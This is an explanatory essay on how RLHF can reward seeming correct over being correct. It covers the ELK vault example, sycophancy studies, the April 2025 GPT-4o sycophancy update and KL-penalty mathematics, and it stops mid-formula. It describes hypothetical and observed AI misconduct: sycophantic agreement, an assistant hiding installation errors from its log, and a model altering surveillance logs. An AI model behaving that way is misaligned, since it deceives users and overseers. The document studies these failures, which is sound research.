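# Being correct and seeming correct: which one training on human ratings favours

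## Two policies that earn the same reward

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them partly on ratings. A person, or another model standing in for a person, rates a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nobody has to write down in advance what a good answer is, but raters can only reward what looks good to them. A model can therefore earn high ratings either by giving the answer it takes to be true or by giving the one the rater is likely to approve. On many questions these are the same answer, so two models may have identical training records even though one has learned to report what it takes to be true and the other to please the rater. They may then behave quite differently after training, on questions where the two answers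 differ.

### How training on ratings works

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable weights. Given a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it produces an answer by sampling one word after another. The model's policy is the rule it follows to turn a question into an answer. Training on ratings changes the policy by changing the weights.

The textbook case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made out of its earlier model GPT-3. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe it, the company hired about 40 contractors, had them write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. That gave the base policy, the model as it stands before training on ratings begins. The rest went in four steps:

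1. The model produces several answers to the same prompt.
2. A contractor ranks them, between four and nine at a time. A ranking of four contains 6 pairwise comparisons, a ranking of nine contains 36.
3. The developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score and so predicts which of two answers a contractor would prefer.
4. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimization algorithm shifts the policy's weights towards answers with higher scores.

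The score has a definite meaning. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), its predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean 50 percent, a lead of one point about 73 percent, a lead of two points about 88 percent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the rankings as closely as possible. In the fourth step the quantity to be raised, for a prompt x and an answer y, is

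r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π is the policy in training, π₀ the base policy, and β a number that the developers choose. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's answers away from those of the base policy. (Ouyang and colleagues also tried an added term that keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text.)

Neither formula includes truth. It can enter only through the contractor's judgement, which depends on what the contractor has been told to look for. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness first while gathering training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. In the fourth step, no person looks at the answers. The InstructGPT team used 31,000 prompts there with no human labels, relying on a reward model that predicted the choices of contractors outside its training group about 70 percent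 of the time. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had recommended this division, in which one stage learns what to achieve and another learns how to achieve it. Any mistake the first stage makes about what to achieve carries over to the second.

### Honest, correct and convincing

An honest policy gives the answer the model takes to be true, while a rater-pleasing policy gives the answer the rater is most likely to approve, whether or not it is true. Neither name implies a motive. A rater-pleasing policy may only predict what a person would conclude from the evidence they can see, and give that as its answer.

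An honest policy can also be wrong. If the text that a model learned from has the wrong year for a battle, an honest policy gives that year, while a rater-pleasing policy may give the right one because the rater has a reference book open. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to measure honesty, but they would have had to compare the model's answer with its "belief" about the correct answer, which they had no way to read. They instead measured truthfulness, the match between the answer and the world. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarizing, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3. This improvement shows that ratings can reward truthfulness, but it doesn't show which policy training had found, since a policy that only pleases raters will also stop inventing facts if the raters catch the inventions.

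Suppose for the moment that the model's own beliefs are right. Every answer it could give then falls into one of four cells.

| | Looks correct to the rater | Looks wrong to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Both policies give it | The honest policy gives it; the rater-pleasing policy avoids it if something else looks better |
| Incorrect | The honest policy avoids it; the rater-pleasing policy gives it if it looks better than the truth | Neither policy gives it |

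Which cell an answer falls in depends on the rater as much as on the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a hypothetical model that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, though it would call this a superstition if asked directly. With a level-headed rater, "nothing happens" is correct and looks correct (top left), so training favours it under either policy. With a superstitious rater, the same answer is correct but looks incorrect (top right), while "seven years of bad luck" is incorrect but looks correct.

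The two policies give different answers only to questions where the best-looking answer is not the true one. Developers can't tell from ratings on all other questions which policy a model has learned, no matter how many ratings they collect.

### The vault and the diamond

*Inaccessible Information* (2020), by Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, starts from a model that predicts what a person called Alice will say next. Anyone can check such predictions, but the model may make them using a detailed representation of what Alice is thinking, and nobody can check a statement about that. A model trained to talk about Alice's thoughts may instead learn to give whichever answer will make the trainer happiest. Christiano called this the instrumental policy. His 2021 post, subtitled *a problem and three ideas*, compared an "instrumental" model with an "intended" one. Both have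 the same picture of the world and do almost all the same computation, but at the last step the intended model translates its picture into words, while the instrumental model uses the picture to predict what the people who label the training data would say. If the picture includes someone blackmailing Alice tomorrow, the intended model mentions the blackmail when asked, whereas the instrumental model mentions it only if the labelers would have noticed.

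*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021) gives the fullest statement of this problem. It describes a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's locks, traps and other devices in combinations too complicated for the owners to follow. The system relies on a predictor, a network that takes in the view from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera will record if the system carries them out. People judge the predicted videos, and the system picks actions whose video looks good to them. This protects the diamond as long as the camera shows what is in the room. It fails if some sequence of actions swaps the diamond for a fake or interferes with the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's retelling, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the raters see a safe diamond, and the system earns its reward.

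The natural remedy is to ask the predictor what happened. If it is accurate, the tampering must affect its computation somewhere, because otherwise it would forecast the video incorrectly. So the designers add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope it will keep answering truthfully in hard ones.

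Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce, in a setting simple enough to reason about. The direct translator, which is the honest policy, reads the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and reports "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The human simulator, which is the rater-pleasing policy, uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person would believe after seeing them, and reports that.

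Another of Christiano's posts, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, has a formula for the answer that an idealized person would give, which makes the fault of the human simulator easy to see:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, ω is what the person observes, s is a possible course of events, and O(s) is what that course of events would look like. The person works out how probable each course of events is, given the observation, and uses those probabilities to answer the question. In one course of events, the diamond is safe. In another, a thief has it, but the camera shows a perfect picture of it. O(s) is the same for both, so HumanAnswer is the same too, however carefully the person reasons. The direct translator can give different answers for the two because its answer is not computed from O(s).

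Both reporters answer correctly on the easy cases. If the labels are perfect, the two have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and Christiano and colleagues conclude, "It's not obvious which one gradient descent would find." Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss. If the people who label the data ever make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and gets a lower loss than the other reporter.

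Better labels help less than one might expect. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person run the vault, tamper with it on purpose, and then label the result truthfully. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses, the operator might think of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploit number 9. A reporter that simulates an observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss the tampering, but one that simulates an observer who checks all hundred will report it. The second reporter still cannot report tampering that relies on physics no human knows, so better labels raise the standard for looking correct but do not ensure that the answers are correct.

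Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so one conceivable failure was enough for them to reject a method. They present the human simulator as a possible result of training, not a predicted one. They find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator instead, since the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. They also note that people who are optimistic about AI alignment often seem to count on this.

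"What the model takes to be true" may also lack a definite meaning. Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of a model's knowledge, only signs of it: the question concerns something concrete, the rival answers are far apart, some feature of the model's computation tracks the thing in question, and the model's predictions are good because of that feature. A commenter on *a problem and three ideas* objected that the "real" answer was badly underspecified, since people set up the training and any answer is in the end a human one. Christiano granted that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but held that it plainly differs from imitating what a person would say, because people can be mistaken or manipulated. His example was a model that says "No one entered the datacenter" when someone did, and then alters the surveillance logs to hide it. The commenter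 replied that if the visitor had permission to be there, "no one" might be a fair answer to someone asking about a break-in. Both points seem right. The distinction between the two policies is clear for the altered logs and blurred for the authorized visitor, and the question is important because of cases like the altered logs.

The vault differs from ordinary RLHF in that its reporter learns to match human answers, while a chatbot learns to win human approval. Training on approval can reward better answers than training on human answers can, since a rater can recognize a good answer that he or she could not have written. But both have the same underlying problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses RLHF with raters who see only part of what happens, and one of the failures it defines is "deceptive inflation". Scott Emmons, who worked on the paper, explained this failure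 on AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024) using the example of a child who wants to go and play, and so sweeps the mess under the furniture, which raises the parents' estimate of how tidy the room is. The formal definition compares the policy with a reference policy, which gives a baseline for calling the estimate inflated and a reason to attribute the inflation to the policy.

### What decides between them

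Which policy a model learns depends on how much reward each one earns, how easily training produces it, and how much computation it needs for each answer.

A policy of being correct and a policy of seeming correct earn different rewards only when the correct answer differs from the one that seems correct to raters. Which policy then earns more depends on the raters, and if they make predictable mistakes, seeming correct earns more. When the rewards are equal, the policy that training produces depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A method might favour the policy with the shorter description or the one that needs less computation, and these may not be the same policy. The effort needed to produce an answer is also separate from the complexity of the rule behind it. On some questions the model can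 find the truth more easily than it can construct a convincing falsehood, while on others it can't find the truth but can still produce something that sounds right.

Training may also produce a mix of the two policies. Gradient descent changes weights a little at a time, and it doesn't require the model to treat all questions alike. A model might report what it takes to be true in arithmetic, where raters check the sums, but tell raters what they like to hear about their poems. It might also have learned a conditional policy of being honest when the rater can check the answer and otherwise saying what pleases the rater.

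## Which rater mistakes reward pleasing the rater

A rater is likely to make mistakes when the true answer differs from the one that looks best. These mistakes favour the rater-pleasing policy in training if they lower only the honest policy's reward, but not if they lower both policies' rewards equally.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose a rater judges 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 60 of them wrong. A policy earns a point whenever its answer matches the rater's, and an honest policy answers all 1,000 correctly.

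If the 60 mistakes are random, they can't be predicted from the questions. The honest policy gives 1,000 true answers and matches 940 ratings. The rater-pleasing policy gives the answer the rater is most likely to approve, which is the true answer on every question, so it also matches 940.

Now suppose that 50 of the 60 mistakes are systematic, meaning that a policy can predict them. For example, 50 of the questions might be about popular misconceptions that the rater believes. The honest policy still matches 940 ratings. A perfect rater-pleasing policy repeats the misconceptions and matches 990, missing only the 10 random slips.

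No real model predicts people perfectly. If the rater-pleasing policy mispredicts the rater's usual verdict on m questions, spread evenly over the 1,000, it loses a point on each of them, except on the 1 percent where a random slip makes the rater's verdict match its answer. Its score is then 990 − 0.98m, which falls to 940 when m is about 51. A policy that predicts the rater's usual verdict less than about 95 percent of the time would therefore score higher by giving true answers.

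A policy that can answer the questions correctly doesn't need to predict every verdict from scratch. It can answer truthfully by default and depart from the truth only where it predicts that the rater will make a mistake. If it correctly predicts 10 of the 50 systematic mistakes and wrongly predicts 3 others, it scores 940 + 10 − 3 = 947. It scores higher than it would by always answering truthfully as long as more than half of its departures match the rater's mistakes. So a model could move from answering truthfully to pleasing the rater in small steps, each of which raises its score.

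Training rewards a false answer over a true one only if the rater is more likely than not to approve the false one. If raters choose at random whenever a question is hard, both answers get the same reward on average, so knowing that raters are unreliable on some questions isn't enough to tell which answer training favours.

The same holds when raters compare answers. If they choose the better answer 88 percent of the time, it has a lead of two points. Reversing a random 10 percent of the choices lowers those figures to 80 percent and about 1.4 points, so the better answer still leads. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models with randomly corrupted labels. With a quarter of the labels corrupted, accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model scores the better answer higher, was 80 percent, close to the result with clean labels. With half corrupted, it was 76 percent,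 and it fell to about chance only when all the labels were random.

Collecting more ratings averages out random mistakes but not systematic ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, add that checking whether raters agree may not reveal the systematic ones either, because people who work under the same conditions may make the same mistakes. For example, they hypothesise that prolonged stress shifts raters' judgement, though they have not measured this.

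An overall error rate therefore doesn't determine which policy gains. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a large public set of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, are noisy. If those errors were random, they would mostly slow training down. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they are. In two RLHF datasets, it found that annotators' inconsistency leaned in particular directions, and that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6 percent of prompts. Because harm ratings have no answer key, these results are evidence that the inconsistency isn't random, but they don't show how many ratings were mistaken.

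### When the honest policy is not the best fit

The rater-pleasing policy fits the ratings better than the honest policy does because it copies the raters' systematic errors. As Christiano pointed out, more data does not correct this, because each new batch of ratings with the same errors adds to the rater-pleasing policy's advantage.

The example of the 1,000 questions shows how fast this can happen. Suppose we allow a 6 percent chance that the rater will disagree with the honest policy, and a 1 percent chance that the rater will disagree with the rater-pleasing policy. Each rating then favours the rater-pleasing policy by about a quarter of a bit on average, where one bit doubles the odds. If the training method starts out favouring the honest policy by 1,000 bits, or odds of 2^1000 to one, that lead is gone after a little over 4,000 questions. Gradient descent does not weigh odds in this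 way, but the calculation shows why Christiano expected even a small advantage to win in a large enough dataset, however strongly the inductive bias favours honesty.

If a model is trained to reproduce human answers word for word, an honest policy would also lose reward for putting the truth differently. A true answer can be worded in many ways, and predicting which wording a person will choose takes some understanding of how that person thinks.

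Christiano's remedy was to have the model produce pairs of answers instead of trying to match human ones. People would record a judgement only where they were confident that one answer was unambiguously worse. Training would penalise the worse answer and ignore pairs without a judgement. Differences in wording would then no longer affect training, and neither would mistakes the rater was unsure about. If our rater declined to judge 200 of the 1,000 questions, and 45 of the 50 systematic mistakes were among them, the rater-pleasing policy's lead would shrink from 50 points to 5.

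The last 5 points are the hard part, because on those questions the rater is confident and wrong. Christiano hoped that people could use the model itself to help. His example was a person who counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden from view. If the model has no information about that chair either, training on the wrong count does not favour dishonesty. If it does have that information, people could ask it how they might have gone wrong, and its explanation would only need to be plausible enough for them to withhold judgement. But the same leniency would protect a model that produces plausible but made-up accounts of human error. Christiano argued that this training would at least not favour the made-up accounts. He also thought the approach still had many problems, and that it was not obvious whether they could be solved.

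### What raters reward in practice

The remedy depends on raters seldom being confident and wrong in a predictable direction. One such error is preferring sycophantic responses, which endorse a user's view even though it is false. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much human preferences reward sycophancy.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. It then fitted a statistical model that used these features to predict which answer the human rater had preferred. The model was right about 71 percent of the time on pairs it had not seen, roughly as good as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than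 about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. On this evidence, raters reward both, and a false answer that agrees with the user beats an otherwise similar true one only if the agreement helps it more than the falsehood hurts it.

A second experiment compared truthful and sycophantic replies directly. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The sycophantic reply to each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so it was about as persuasive as the method could make it. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred this reply to a bare correction 95 percent of the time, probably in large part because of presentation, since the bare correction gave no details. When the truthful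 reply also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply 45 percent of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also showed each of these pairs to five crowdworkers without internet access. The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so vanity can't explain their mistakes. They could not always tell which of two good arguments was for the true claim.

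Agreement is not always a mistake, because both policies agree with the user when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a model grade whether the user's claim was valid as well as how agreeable each answer was. The table gives their margins, meaning how many percentage points more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

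| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference comes from cases where agreeing is right. The rater-pleasing policy would gain in the bottom row, where the datasets differ. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people using an open website, and its voters strongly favoured answers that supported invalid claims about morals and relationships. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, and they slightly favoured answers that did not support such claims.

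So raters' mistakes depend a good deal on who the raters are and what they have been asked to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even correct ratings could teach a model that agreeing with users is rewarded, if most users in the dataset are right. Ratings also don't explain all sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was present before preference training, which raised it in only 4 of 9 comparisons.

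### When the raters are experts

Crowdworkers without internet access are easy to mislead, and specialists also make many mistakes. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long research reports written by AI systems. The specialists chose the research questions from fields in which they had published. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests to which the researchers knew the answer. The specialists got 60.8 percent of these right, even though their full pay depended on passing the tests.

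The researchers planted an error, such as a misattributed citation or an overstated conclusion, in four out of five of the hidden claims. This proportion allows a rough estimate of the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a rater approves, if we assume the score counts only whether the expert accepted or rejected a claim. The experts would have approved about 24 percent of the false claims even if they had rejected every sound one, and 39 percent if they were equally accurate on both kinds.

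Experts did better when Huang and colleagues had AI systems challenge their verdicts with evidence and then let the experts decide whether to change them. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9 percent. Much of the original error therefore came from what the experts had missed, and they could correct it once it was pointed out.

Experts can also be fairly reliable from the start. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), experts graded 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with planted errors. Their scores were within one point of each other 85 percent of the time, and no grader was much more generous than another. Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, but a proof is at least self-contained and comes with a marking scheme, whereas checking a claim in a research report may mean reading a dozen papers.

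Error rates like these help the rater-pleasing policy only if the errors are predictable, and some evidence suggests they are. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), fluent and well-organized answers led evaluators to fill in gaps and overlook contradictions. An answer that mentioned the right countries or institutions could also seem correct even when the connections between them were wrong. A model can learn to write fluently, organize its answers well, and mention the right names. The study describes recurring patterns in how people judged but does not count how often each one changed a verdict.

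Giving raters an AI assistant may make their mistakes easier to predict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people checking facts on which an AI fact-checker was unsure. Some versions of the assistant helped people when its verdict was right but misled them when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. Showing only the evidence the assistant had found raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where its verdict was right, without lowering accuracy where it was wrong. Raters who adopt an assistant's mistakes will tend to make the same mistakes as each other, and a model trained on data similar to the assistant's may be good at predicting them.

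Raters also reject correct answers, which directly lowers the honest policy's reward. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 cases in which GPT-4o or o3-mini, two OpenAI models, disagreed with human labels. The annotators were wrong in 41.9 percent of GPT-4o's supposed errors and 28.6 percent of o3-mini's. The sample is tiny, but the share of disagreements caused by rater error should grow as models improve. In the example of 1,000 questions, rater error causes all 60 disagreements with the always-correct policy.

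### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can make systematic mistakes while reasoning perfectly well. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a person rates an AI system partly on an estimate of what was out of sight. Training then raises J_obs, the average value that the system's results appear to have, when the person wants it to raise J, their real average value. If E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the results and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates them, then

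J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the policy that is actually best, the rater overestimates it more (higher E⁺) and its results look better (higher J_obs). It shows overjustification if, by the same comparison, the rater underestimates it less (lower E⁻) but it does the task worse (lower J).

The paper's main theorem applies when the policy that looks best is not the best policy, and the same events always look the same to the rater. The policy that looks best must then commit at least one of the two faults. It has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so by the formula its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher too. That requires a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which is overjustification.

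In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can log errors normally or hide them. Using values invented for illustration, a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, a failure with a hidden error −6, and not trying 0. Installation succeeds half the time. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 75 percent chance that it never tried, and so values the outcome at 0.25 × −6 = −1.5.

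| | Success | Failure as it is | Failure as the rater sees it | Real average | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal log | 6 | −4 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| Errors hidden | 6 | −6 | −1.5 | 0 | 2.25 |

Hiding errors looks better to the rater than normal logging, even though it is worse, so training on these ratings favours it. Training favours normal logging only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds. *When Your AIs Deceive You* trained simulated agents on its own version of the problem, and they switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where the theory predicted. A rater who knew that the assistant always tries and always hides its failures would value an empty log at −6, and the apparent average would drop to the real one.

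Overjustification happens when the rater is too suspicious. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, and the rater takes the silence to mean that the assistant did no work. The assistant then gets more reward for printing a long report that the rater would rather not read. On AXRP, Emmons compared this to a child who carries a broom past parents who are trying to watch television, to show them that the cleaning is under way. The system can develop either fault without any idea of what the rater believes, because trial and error will find whatever earns approval.

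Designers could try to correct for what the rater did not see. In four simulated cases where ordinary training chose the wrong action, a method that took the rater's limited view into account chose the right one in three. In the fourth, more ratings would not help, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so ratings can't show how much the rater values each outcome. The method also requires knowing what the rater would believe on seeing each possible log, which is hard to establish for real people.

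### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and on 28 April it started to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory and newer data were used. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to a focus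 on short-term feedback.

Changing the weights given to different signals can reverse what training rewards, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal takes one point off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds two. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery loses 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it gains 0.2. OpenAI did not publish its real weights and called its explanation an early assessment, so how much each change contributed is unknown. How much a given bias in the reward changes a model's behaviour also depends on how strongly training optimises for that reward.

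Before release, some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly "off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted those results over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

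The user trial could hardly have caught the problem because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had begun to reward. If users predictably approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a test that measures approval. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

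## How optimization pressure and the KL penalty set the drift

The same reward bias can barely change a model's answers or change most of them, depending on how hard training pushes towards high reward and how often the base policy already gave the favoured kind of answer. When training includes a KL penalty, a short formula combines these two factors.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

With π₀ again the base policy and r(x, y) the reward for answer y to prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

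average reward − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers that π gives, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. In this formula β is the optimization pressure, the inverse of the β that multiplied the penalty in the InstructGPT formula, so a high β here means a weak penalty. Both conventions are common.

If π can be any distribution over answers, the best one is

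π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀ · e^(βr) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that no other policy does better, solve this equation for r and put the result into the quantity to be maximized, which becomes

(1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

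Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base policy agrees with it in 20 percent of its answers. The reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. The formula multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β. At β = 1, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so about 40 percent of answers agree. The table extends this example to stronger pressure and to base policies that agree less often.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 20% | Starting from 1% | Starting from 0.01% |
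|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 20 | 83% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 148 | 97% | 60% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 69% |

The best policy in this example agrees with the rater most of the time and corrects the rater otherwise. At β = 3, starting from 20 percent agreement, it gets an average reward of 0.83 and a penalty of 0.31, for a net of 0.52. Always agreeing would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.54, for a net of 0.46. Always correcting would get no reward and still have a penalty of 0.07. Because of the penalty, the best policy keeps some probability on every answer that the base policy could give, including the bad ones. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that once training with a KL penalty is close to its optimum, making bad outputs rarer lowers the quantity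 that training maximizes.

A lead of one unit is a large bias, because raters then prefer the agreeing answer 73 percent of the time. The individual features that Sharma and colleagues analysed each shifted preferences by at most about 6 percentage points. If raters prefer agreement 56 percent of the time, its lead is 0.24 units. Starting from 20 percent, agreement then rises to 24 percent at β = 1, 34 percent at β = 3 and 74 percent at β = 10. Only the product of pressure and lead matters here, so a weak bias can have the same effect as a strong one if the optimization pressure is higher.

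### When agreement becomes more common

Real answers don't come with just two rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when rewards vary within each group. Let g(x, y) be any feature of an answer, for example 1 if it agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Their covariance theorem gives the change that training makes to the average of g:

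average g after − average g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base policy's answers. It is positive if answers with the feature tend to have above-average values of e^(βr). The proof uses the formula for π*, by which the average of g after training is the base policy's average of g · e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the base policy's average of g gives the covariance divided by Z.

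For a yes/no feature this becomes

change in share = p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of agreeing and correcting answers under the base policy, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) within each group. In the example at β = 3, m₁ is 20.1, m₀ is 1 and Z is 4.8. The change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 19.1 / 4.8, or about 63 points, which takes agreement from 20 to 83 percent.

The product p₁p₀ is largest when the base policy agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost always gives the same kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy that is confident in its knowledge, whatever the user believes, hardly drifts. This holds under moderate pressure, but enough pressure will make the policy drift unless its starting share of agreement is exactly zero. The table shows that for agreement to reach half of all answers, β times the lead must be 1.4 if the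 base policy starts at 20 percent, 4.6 if it starts at 1 percent and 9.2 if it starts at 0.01 percent. Each tenfold cut in the starting share raises the required value by about 2.3.

Under weak pressure, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is roughly β · p₁ · p₀ times the difference between the two groups' average rewards. Under strong pressure, the highest rewards matter more than the averages. Suppose that every agreeing answer earns 1, while 99 percent of correcting answers earn 0 and the remaining 1 percent, which are superb, earn 5. Agreement has the higher average, and at β = 0.5 its share rises from 20 to 27 percent. At β = 1 its share is back to 22 percent, and at β = 2 it is below 1 percent, because the superb corrections now make up nearly all answers. Similarly, on a prompt where corrections score higher on average, a few very persuasive falsehoods can dominate once the pressure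 is high enough. Knowing which kind of answer scores higher on average is therefore not enough to predict the effect of strong optimization.

### From comparisons to the reward

Optimization amplifies a tilt in the reward but does not create it, so the tilt must come from the comparisons that the reward model learned from. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can directly separate the rewards of the two groups. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a mixed-pair bias statistic, which is the average over these pairs of the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If some set of scores can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, and the reward model has learned those scores, the statistic equals the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. A positive statistic then means that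 weak optimization makes the model more sycophantic.

The average log-odds can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are polished and beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the rest are crude and win only 1 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, but the crude answers lose so heavily that the average log-odds is −0.09. Very weak optimization pressure would therefore make agreement slightly rarer. At β = 1, however, training removes nearly all the crude answers and makes the polished ones more common, so agreement rises from 20 to 25 percent.

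A real reward model won't fit the preferences exactly, so the guarantee is weaker: the reward gap is at least the bias statistic minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error on mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10 and 90 percent, the statistic must exceed 0.22 to guarantee a tilt towards agreement. That corresponds to raters who prefer the agreeing answer about 55.5 percent of the time.

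Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters show this bias most strongly when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may share the misconception. They did not test this.

### Choosing the best of N answers

Developers can also use a reward model without changing any weights. In best-of-N sampling, the base policy produces N answers and developers keep the one the reward model scores highest. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, the selected answer agrees whenever at least one of the N answers does. If the base policy agrees 20 percent of the time, the selected answer agrees 59 percent of the time with N = 4 and 97 percent with N = 16. If the base policy agrees 1 percent of the time, those figures are 4 and 15 percent.

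When the scores of the two groups overlap, the change in the average of g is

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

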